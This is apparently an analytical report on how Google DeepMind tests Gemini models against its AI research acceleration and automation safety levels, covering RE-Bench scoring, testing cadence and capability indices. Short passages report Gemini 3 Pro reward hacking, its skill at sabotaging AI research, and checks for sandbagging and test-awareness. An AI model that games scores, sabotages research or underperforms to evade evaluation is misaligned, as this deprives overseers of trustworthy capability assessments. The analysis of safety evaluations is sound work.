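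The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) grades eight companies on their written policies and on other subjects, including current harms and information sharing. Fortune (2025) reported that a panel of AI academics and governance experts graded the companies using public material and survey answers from five of them. Google DeepMind got a C, or 2.08 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and came third behind Anthropic (2.67) and OpenAI (2.31). It had received a C-, or 1.76, in the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

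Google DeepMind got a C+ for its safety framework, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. It got a D for "existential safety", and no company did better. The D is probably more relevant to the research levels. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. Automated AI research is one way they might reach superintelligence.

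The two assessments disagree about how Google compares with other companies. Stelling and colleagues put it one percentage point below Meta, while the Future of Life Institute scored it almost twice as high as Meta. Stelling's team attributes such differences to its narrower focus on written commitments, whereas the Index also counts things like safety research. Neither assessment covers version 3.1, whose firmer conditions might have raised Google's scores a little, but probably not on pausing, where the text still makes no commitment.

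## Testing Gemini models against the levels before Gemini 4

Google uses tests to tell when a model is close enough to one of the research levels to need safeguards. It judged that no Gemini model before Gemini 4 came that close. Its main evidence came from RE-Bench, a public set of short machine learning tasks. Gemini models roughly matched a good human solution on these tasks in August 2025 and scored about a quarter higher by February 2026. They stayed below Google's alert threshold, which the company had set above human performance.

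### From a test score to a decision

A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment before Google decides whether to release it and with which safeguards. Google has not reported that any model before Gemini 4 reached the alert threshold for AI research, so these later steps are easier to see in other areas.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini team's technical report, Google responded by testing cyber skills more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Google DeepMind later found that Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. The model solved none of 13 new challenges simulating complete attacks from start to finish, so Google concluded that it was still below the critical level.

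The outcome was less clear for biological and other weapons. Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several ideas at once, had reached the level. It released the model with extra safeguards and later concluded that the model had been below the level.

All of this relies on testing often enough. Google DeepMind's original rule, a test at every sixfold rise in effective compute, works only if the trigger is set at no more than a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level. Suppose a model would reach the level at 100 units. With the trigger at 15, a model tested at 14 could go unnoticed, but the next test would come at 84, before it reached the level. With the trigger at 25, a model tested at 24 could go unnoticed, and the next test would come at 144, after it had reached the level.

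Unlike tests at fixed dates, the sixfold rule would also have made Google test more often as progress sped up. At the invented growth rate used earlier, 12x a year, effective compute takes nearly nine months to grow sixfold. If the pace of progress doubled, it would take a little over four months.

Google replaced the rule in February 2025, before it published any of the results below. *Gemini 2.5* refers to tests at a "regular cadence", with extra tests when Google sees or expects exceptional progress, but gives no interval. Since version 3.0, an updated model has needed a new assessment only if its abilities have grown materially. Staff check for such growth with general tests of coding, reasoning and other skills, for example when a training run ends. This trigger can also keep up with faster progress, provided that staff recognise a material increase.

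The safety margin relies on abilities improving fairly smoothly, so that testing today's model tells us something about future models. In *Gemini 2.5*, the Gemini team wrote that if a model is below the alert threshold, models are "unlikely" to reach the level before the next regular test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card (a short public document about a model's uses and test results), states more firmly that Google "can assume" they will not.

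### What RE-Bench asks a model to do

Wijk and colleagues at METR introduced RE-Bench, the Research Engineering Benchmark, in 2024. It has seven tasks, each of which takes a human expert several hours. Google uses only the five that don't need internet access, which it forbids in these tests for security reasons. The model works as an agent, meaning software lets it run code, see the results and try again.

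In a task called Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make it run faster without changing the resulting model. The original script takes 300 seconds, a human reference solution takes 94 seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got it down to 47 seconds.

To compare different tasks, the benchmark puts every result on a common scale:

score = (*y* − *y*ₛ) / (*y*ᵣ − *y*ₛ)

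Here *y* is the agent's result, *y*ₛ is the result of the poor but valid solution it starts with, and *y*ᵣ is the result of the task author's reference solution. An agent that improves nothing scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. Above 1, the score depends heavily on what *y* measures, as the script shows.

| Running time | Score if *y* is the time in seconds | Score if *y* is the logarithm of the time |
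|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 94 seconds (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 47 seconds (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| 29 seconds | 1.32 | 2.01 |
| Almost 0 | 1.46 | No limit |

Google DeepMind described the 47-second result as double the human baseline score. That matches the ratio of 94 to 47 but does not match either column of the table. The difference could matter because Google's alert threshold is an average over all the tasks. If one of five scores were 2 instead of 1.23, the average would be 0.15 higher.

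Each agent has a total of 32 hours per task, which Google divided into 16 two-hour attempts for Gemini 3 Pro. Google ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and took the best score in each sample. These scores are used to estimate how well an agent would do with 16 attempts and how much that varies by luck.

Counting only the best attempt favours an agent that occasionally does very well. If one attempt in ten finds an excellent solution, a set of 16 attempts will include at least one 81% of the time. Running many attempts and keeping the best is a reasonable way to use AI when a score identifies the best one, but in much of research nobody has such a score. The Scaling Law Experiment is closer to that situation, because the agent can't see its score and so couldn't pick its best attempt. Google averages all the attempts in this task instead.

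The method can also reward luck. In one attempt, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it had time for another scoring run to "perhaps get a lucky low validation loss" (a low error on data kept out of training). Google listed this as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task better. Since RE-Bench is public, a model may also have seen solutions to its tasks during training. Both problems raise scores, so they are more likely to cause a false alarm than to make Google miss a dangerous model.

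### The results from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.8

| Model and date | RE-Bench result | Attempts per task | Acceleration level | Automation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mid-2025 | Best runs at 50% to 125% of the best human-written solutions | 24 of two hours, and 64 of 45 minutes | "Likely no" | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Average 0.96 | At least 20 | "Likely no" | Not reached |
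| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Average 1.04 | 24 of two hours | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Average 1.27 | Not given | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | None in the model card | None given | Unlikely, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | None in the model card | None given | Unlikely, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
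| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | None in the model card | None given | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | None in the model card | None given | Unlikely, based on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unlikely, based on Gemini 3.7 Flash |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human experts on two of the five tasks. The Gemini team was most interested in its work on another problem, Restricted Architecture MLM, which asks for a language model that avoids basic operations, such as division, that standard designs depend on. In one attempt, Gemini took ideas from a published alternative called MLP-Mixer, and the team commented that it had used knowledge in place of creativity. Human researchers also borrow published ideas, but this works only if someone has already published something close to the answer.

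*Gemini 2.5* explains that the alert threshold was a specific average score, which the team did not publish. The team set it above human performance because it expected AI to match people especially early on RE-Bench tasks, which are short and need little background knowledge. It had no dedicated test for the acceleration level. It reasoned that a model too weak to set off the automation alert probably couldn't help much with research either. It therefore answered only "Likely no" for the acceleration level, though the report's summary table omits "likely".

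In August 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gave the first average, 0.96, and used the same reasoning. Deep Think did better on some tasks and worse on others, so it was about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro overall. Google also checked Deep Think's transcripts for reward hacking and found no invalid results.

Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other tasks. The gain on the Scaling Law Experiment is notable because the agent had to do well without seeing a score. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that the aggregate score was still "substantially below the alert threshold". It answered "No" for the acceleration level, dropping the "likely" from its earlier answer, although its evidence was still a test of automation.

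Outside testers, whom Google did not name, found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research but did not consistently succeed when the sabotage took many steps. This is some independent evidence that the model struggled with long tasks, though neither level measures skill at sabotage.

By February 2026 the average had risen to 1.27. Some of the gain may have come from testing Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode. Google again said that the model was below the alert threshold. The published scores therefore show only that the threshold, if it had not changed, was above 1.27.

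After that, the model cards no longer include RE-Bench scores. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind argued that neither model was likely to reach a critical level because neither was materially more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas the Framework covers. It was sensible to compare both models with the last one it had fully tested, because a series of small gains could have added up unnoticed if it had compared each model only with the one before.

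The conclusion is hard to reconcile with some of Gemini 3.6 Flash's other results. It scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a test of long software engineering tasks, it scored 49%, compared with 12%. Google may have had a good reason to discount these gains. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro might have done better on both tests in Deep Think mode. But RE-Bench also tests machine learning engineering, and a 50% higher score on a similar test seems like a material increase that should trigger a new assessment. The card includes neither a new RE-Bench score nor an explanation of why the gain didn't count.

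Google assessed the next model separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which links to a longer report, explains that the model can complete individual coding tasks but can't chain them into a whole research workflow without human help. The model was therefore below the alert threshold for both levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), published a month later, relies on that assessment for the new model.

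### What a score on short tasks can rule out

The acceleration level is about the pace of AI progress, and the automation level is about everything a research team does, so neither is about short tasks. Google has published no rule for converting a RE-Bench average into either level.

The conversion would depend on facts that RE-Bench doesn't measure, such as how much of a research project consists of the kind of work it tests. Suppose a model does all of that work instantly and doesn't help with anything else. The project would go 1.4 times as fast if such work took up 30% of its time and 2.5 times as fast if it took up 60%, but the model's RE-Bench score would be the same. Knowing the share would still only give the speed of research projects, and AI progress also depends on computing power.

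The main gap between RE-Bench and the automation level is the length of the work. RE-Bench gives an agent a goal, a starting solution and usually a score, and lets it try 16 times. A research team has to choose its own goals and may work on one for months. If a project has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the project without a mistake only 36% of the time. People notice and recover from many of their mistakes, but a two-hour attempt gives little evidence of whether a model would do so months into a project.

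An average can also hide a weakness. A model that scored 2.5 on two tasks, 1.2 on a third and almost nothing on the other two would average about 1.27, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it could hardly replace a team whose work required all five skills.

For these reasons, a high score can't show that a model has reached a level. Google's defence is that a low score can still show that it hasn't. A research team's work includes tasks like those in RE-Bench, so a model that can't do them can't do the team's whole job. That conclusion doesn't require a conversion rule.

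The defence is weaker for the acceleration level, because a model can speed up people's work without being able to do it alone. A model that does poorly on RE-Bench might still save researchers hours a week by finding relevant papers and monitoring training runs. The Gemini team recognised this problem for cyberattacks in *Gemini 2.5*, where it wrote that poor results on its automated hacking tests could rule out full automation but not substantial help to human attackers. Attackers might still work faster on parts of an attack that the tests didn't cover. The same reasoning applies to research, yet the team used a poor RE-Bench result to conclude that its model was probably below the acceleration level too.

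In November 2025, Google DeepMind stated the main condition for its argument, which holds "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low". By then Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 1.04 on the benchmark, RE-Bench. A model that scores 0.2 can't do basic research engineering and is obviously far from replacing a team. But at 1.27, a model does these tasks better, on average, than the people who wrote the reference solutions, so failing at them is no longer grounds for ruling anything out. Google then has to rely on the claim that the rest of research is much harder for the model, which may well be true, but RE-Bench contains no evidence about it.

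I would therefore put the end of the defence at a score of about 1, well before the alert threshold.

Google was right to set the alert above human performance, since an alert at 1 would have gone off while models were still a long way from doing a team's work. But its explanation supports only a threshold somewhere above 1, and doesn't show why a model just below the chosen figure should count as safely short of automating research. Models must also be able to reach the threshold. If every task had a ceiling like the 1.46 in the seconds column above, no model could average 1.5, and an alert set there would never go off.

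A low score is also weak evidence if the model could have done better. Google used automated checks and read transcripts by hand to look for deliberate underperformance by Gemini 3 Pro. It found cases where the model recognised that its surroundings were artificial, but none where the model deliberately underperformed. A more ordinary risk is that the test doesn't bring out the model's full ability. Google used METR's agent software with minimal changes and stopped each attempt after two hours, whereas its own researchers can spend months building better tools around the same model.

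Google's reason for Gemini 3.7 Flash fits the automation level better than a RE-Bench average does, because a model that can't connect tasks without human help can't replace a team, however good it is at each task. But this doesn't settle the acceleration level, because people can connect the tasks while the model does each one much faster than they could. Evidence about acceleration has to come from researchers who use the model in their daily work. Google used such evidence for Gemini 4 Argon, along with its own 74-task "Google RE-Bench".

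## Measuring AI's effect on Google's own research: Gemini 4 Argon

Google can judge the two research levels partly by its own research progress. Under version 3.0, it could also use such evidence to set the alert threshold. The note in version 3.1 covers only whether a model is "near or at" a research level, with Google's progress considered in addition to tests of the model. Google could still base an alert on progress, because Google DeepMind allows any alert threshold to draw on expert assessments and "other sources of information".

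Such an alert could come too late, because Google can measure its pace of progress only afterwards. Suppose the alert is set at 1.5 times the original pace and the acceleration level at twice the original pace. If AI adds a tenth of the original pace every month, the pace will reach the alert after five months and the acceleration level after ten. If staff need five months of results to work out the pace, they will learn that it has reached the alert only when it has already doubled. The alert would have to be much lower to give any warning.

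### Whether anyone tries harder than Google

Google trusts its own experience because it does not expect other groups to put "significantly more effort" into AI research than it does. In mid-2026 several observers doubted that Google was making that much effort. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), based on conversations with half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees, found that poor morale was contributing to late model releases. In August SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* said that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and put the odds of Google reaching the state of the art again at zero. SemiAnalysis pointed to departures from DeepMind's reinforcement learning teams and to poor allocation of computing power, and thought Google's cloud business had won the internal contest for chips.

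That forecast soon looked much too bleak. At the end of September, Google began giving selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon, its first proprietary model above the smaller Flash class in over seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 on the company's index of model intelligence, the same score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Google's recovery doesn't fully justify the assumption, though. Google attributed Argon's unusually good results partly to more organisational investment. If this made that much difference in 2026, Google had been making less than its full effort before, and a more committed group might have got better results from the earlier Gemini models.

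A laboratory also needs more than effort to benefit from AI. Within weeks of Google's finding of no significant acceleration, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further. Anthropic's researchers mainly use Claude, so their experience does not show that they would have got more from Gemini, but it casts doubt on treating Google's gains as the most that other laboratories could get from AI. One laboratory may have reorganised its work around AI agents while another with the same chips and equally good models has not.

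Google's evidence is therefore better at showing that a model has reached the level than that it hasn't. A large acceleration inside Google, traceable to a Gemini model, would show that the model had reached it. If there is no such acceleration, the evidence shows only what Google's staff have achieved so far with their present tools and habits, and a customer or someone who stole the model might do more with better ones.

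### The two findings of October 2026

In its safety report on Argon, Google DeepMind assessed the model against the critical and tracked levels and then made a separate "holistic assessment" of the risks from AI research. That assessment has two findings:

- "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D."
- "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved."

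The first finding bears on the acceleration level and the second on the automation level, but neither uses the Framework's wording. The first implies that no Gemini model had reached the acceleration level, since a speed-up too small to be significant could hardly count as AI progress "substantially accelerating". The second implies that Google had not fully automated its research, which doesn't quite show that a model couldn't do it.

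"End-to-end" refers to the whole process from an idea to a better model, so the finding allows for large gains in some steps. For example, a team might write code five times as fast and still wait just as long for a training run.

Timing also limits the first finding, because any effect Argon has on Google's research will show up only in later models. A steady pace of progress up to Argon is therefore good evidence that earlier Gemini models had not transformed Google's research, but much weaker evidence about Argon itself.

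The report's sections on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each include a part on independent external testing, but the assessment of research risks contains only a threat model and the two findings. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside check on this kind of claim.

### How a capability index works

Google's main evidence for the first finding is the trend in its models' scores on the General Capability Index, an internal measure that begins in late 2024. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that the index had risen at a steady rate and that Argon had scored above the trend.

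Laboratories use indices because no single test can measure progress for long. A hard test is informative only after models stop failing nearly every question and before they answer nearly all of them correctly. An index combines tests of different difficulty into one number.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index that METR used for Anthropic, shows how this can work. Its creators assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

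expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and values of *a* that best fit all the known scores. Models that never took the same test can be placed on the same scale if other models link the tests they took.

On a test with *D* = 2 and *a* = 1, a series of models whose ability rises by one point each time would get these scores:

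| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Gain over the previous model | – | 15 points | 23 points | 23 points | 15 points |

Ability rose steadily throughout, but this test alone would suggest that progress sped up and then slowed down. An index built from many tests avoids that mistake, so Google's trend is better evidence about the pace of progress than the RE-Bench averages the company used for earlier models, which measure how well a model does a few short tasks.

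### What Argon's jump could mean

Argon scored above the old trend, which is the first sign one would expect if an acceleration had begun recently. Decrypt reported that Google attributed the jump to putting more computing power and organisational investment into the model. If so, the jump is a one-off, and AI need not have made research any faster.

Public results fit this explanation fairly well. Argon scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, but only 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model that Google released the same month as Argon. Much of the apparent leap therefore comes from comparing Argon with a large model from February. Argon also produced an average of 62,000 tokens (fragments of text) per task, against 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, which got the same score. However, neither comparison shows how much computation went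 into training Argon, and a laboratory that has fallen behind can also improve quickly by adopting methods that its rivals have already proved.

Later models will help show whether Google has made a one-off gain or is now progressing faster. In the invented figures below, the old trend rises 10 points every six months and Argon is 5 points above it. Later models will stay 5 points above the old trend if the gain was a one-off, but the gap will keep growing if the pace has risen by half.

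| | Old trend | One-off jump | Pace up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Six months later | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| A year later | 120 | 125 | 135 |

Both explanations predict the same score for Argon, and their predictions differ by only 5 points six months later. If individual models typically score 5 points above or below the trend, Google would need about a year to tell the two explanations apart with any confidence. By then, a laboratory that had accelerated would have trained at least one more generation of models at the faster pace.

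Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its safety margin has become too small. A model more capable than the trend predicted seems like a good reason to do so, even if the cause turns out to be harmless, because the extra ability shrinks the margin whether it comes from AI doing research or from more chips.

### What a steady trend can hide

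Even without Argon, a straight line on the index would leave several ways for AI to be changing Google's research.

Most importantly, research may be getting harder, with AI only making up the difference. Suppose Google's models gain 10 points one year through human work alone. If people contribute 6 points the next year and AI contributes 4, the models still gain 10 and the trend line stays straight.

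Google's definition compares progress with the past, so this objection doesn't overturn its conclusion about the acceleration level. The objection matters more for the danger of dependence on AI, since Google would owe two fifths of its progress to AI. Google also found that it is automating parts of its research, which is some evidence that this is already happening.

Changes in computing power can also hide an acceleration. Suppose an index gains one point for every doubling of effective compute. In the first year, Google trains with four times as much computation and its methods become four times as efficient, so each contributes 2 points. In the second year, computation only doubles, contributing 1 point, but methods become eight times as efficient, contributing 3. The index rises 4 points in both years, even though methods improved 50% faster in the second.

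This possibility is serious for Google because SemiAnalysis claimed that Gemini was losing the competition for chips to the cloud business. If that was true and Google's models still improved at the old rate, its researchers must have been finding better methods faster than before, and AI might have helped them. Extra chips can also conceal a slowdown in research. Google's explanation of Argon covers the computation for one model, but separating the effects of computation and research on the whole trend would require a figure for the computation behind every model on the line.

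The index begins in late 2024, so it overlaps with version 2.0's 2020–2024 baseline by a few months at most and can't show whether Google now progresses faster than it did in those years. Reasoning models, which improved faster, also appeared at about the time the index begins, so a straight line since then could reflect steady progress at the new, faster pace.

METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't have quite the same problem. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, most of which Google's index also covers. The baseline therefore can't easily explain why the two companies had opposite results. Either Anthropic has gained more from AI than Google, or the indices and the two companies' growth in computing power differ enough to explain the gap.

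Whether a line is straight also depends on the scale. Four successive models might score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on one index, a gain of 10 each time. Squaring those scores gives 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, with gains of 300, 500 and 700. Both scales put the models in the same order, but only the second shows acceleration. The formula behind the Epoch index fixes the scale by assuming that each extra point of ability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that equal steps need equal amounts of research or have equal effects on the world.

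A company can make the scale more meaningful by tying it to something outside the index. For instance, if 10 points always corresponded to a twelvefold rise in effective compute, a straight line would mean that effective compute was growing at a steady rate, and a doubling of the slope would mean that the pace of progress had doubled. Without such a link, a steady rise in the index may not mean steady progress in the research.

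Of these four objections, Google's stated findings come closest to answering the one about computing power, but only for Argon. They make the one about rising difficulty more plausible. Even a steady trend doesn't resolve the objections about its starting date and scale.

### What people still do

Google also found that AI wrote most of its production code by October 2026, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, Decrypt reported.

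These two figures are compatible. An engineer might ask an agent to fix a fault, reject its first attempt, explain what it misunderstood and accept the second. AI wrote all the code in that change, but the change still counts as one that needed a person.

The 88% is stronger evidence against full automation than the share of AI-written code is for it. But it counts every change equally, whatever its size or importance. If agents made 120 of 1,000 changes alone, those might all be routine corrections, or a few might affect the training of the next flagship model. An average can also hide differences between teams. If 20 teams made equal numbers of changes, two could be working without any human guidance and the average would still be 90%. So if automating one team is enough to reach the automation level, this figure doesn't rule out that the level has been reached, though writing code is only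 part of what a research team does.

The figure also doesn't measure how carefully people check AI's work. "Steering" could mean reading every line or typing one sentence of instructions. The share of changes that somebody reviewed closely enough to notice sabotage would be more useful for assessing the danger that developers come to depend on systems they can't trust.

Counts of code are an even weaker measure of the pace of research. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. Many of its staff still had the impression that AI agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research. In November OpenAI separated its evidence into inputs (such as agent use), the research process, and outputs. It counted lines of code, experiments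 and a version of the Epoch index as outputs, though a company can easily produce more code and experiments without getting better models any sooner.

The length of the tasks that AI can handle helps explain why people remain involved. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from Google and OpenAI with what popular forecasts would imply about the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates derived from the Epoch index and METR's time horizons were 41 times as long as Google's internal figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

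Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. His comparison is good evidence that Google can't yet leave a model to complete a long project unsupervised. It is weaker evidence against AI speeding up research, because a researcher who can divide a week's work into one-hour tasks may be able to run many of them at once. The benchmark figures in his comparison are also extrapolated, so some of the gap between benchmarks and real work may come from forecasting error.

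Google also used its own benchmark, Google RE-Bench, which has 74 tasks, compared with the five it used from METR's RE-Bench. With more tasks, the average score depends much less on luck. If the standard deviation of scores across tasks is 0.5 and the tasks are independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.22 with five tasks and 0.06 with 74. Like METR's tasks, the larger benchmark is more useful for assessing the automation level than the acceleration level.

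### Kavukcuoglu's remark and OpenAI's training data

Six weeks after the safety report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as DeepMind's leader in August, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The headline of *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?"), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, more bluntly presented self-improvement as the reason for Gemini's recovery.

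The remark is compatible with the finding of no significant acceleration, because AI could contribute to progress without changing its pace, as in the example above, where it supplies 4 of a year's 10 points. Kavukcuoglu also made the remark later, after Google's staff had had more time to use Argon.

It is harder to reconcile with Google's explanation of Argon's score, which credits computing power and organisational investment rather than AI improving AI. The two accounts could overlap if "organisational investment" includes building agents into researchers' daily routines. Otherwise, Google has given two different explanations for what seem to be largely the same gains. Finding a large AI-driven acceleration in the safety report would have called for stronger safeguards. Analysts had just written off the laboratory, however, so its new chief had good reason to present it as a leader in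 self-improving AI. A breakdown of Argon's gains into computation, human ideas and AI's contribution would be more useful than either account, although AI's share would be very hard to estimate.

A sharper change appeared in OpenAI's training data in November. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the company's pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

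Standard scaling laws would lead one to expect a slowdown. In a common form, the loss *L* depends on computation *X* like this:

*L* = *E* + *B* / *X*^*p*

*E* is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, and *B* and *p* are constants. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the second term shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's improvement is smaller than the last. If the term started at 1 and shrank by 20% a year, it would fall by 0.20, then 0.16, then 0.13.

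Ten months at seven times the old pace would equal nearly six years of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI is unlikely to have achieved that with more chips alone, because six years of growth at the illustrative rate of 4x a year would multiply computation by about 4,000. Better methods or better data probably account for much of the change, but the loss curve can't show whether people or AI found them. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it expects the largest effect is still to come.

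This doesn't conflict with Google's finding either, because it concerns another company and an earlier stage of development. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then improve with reinforcement learning and other methods before release. Google's index measures general capability, which depends on every stage. A laboratory could therefore make a sudden advance in pretraining while its index kept rising at the usual rate, if the later stages contributed less that year.
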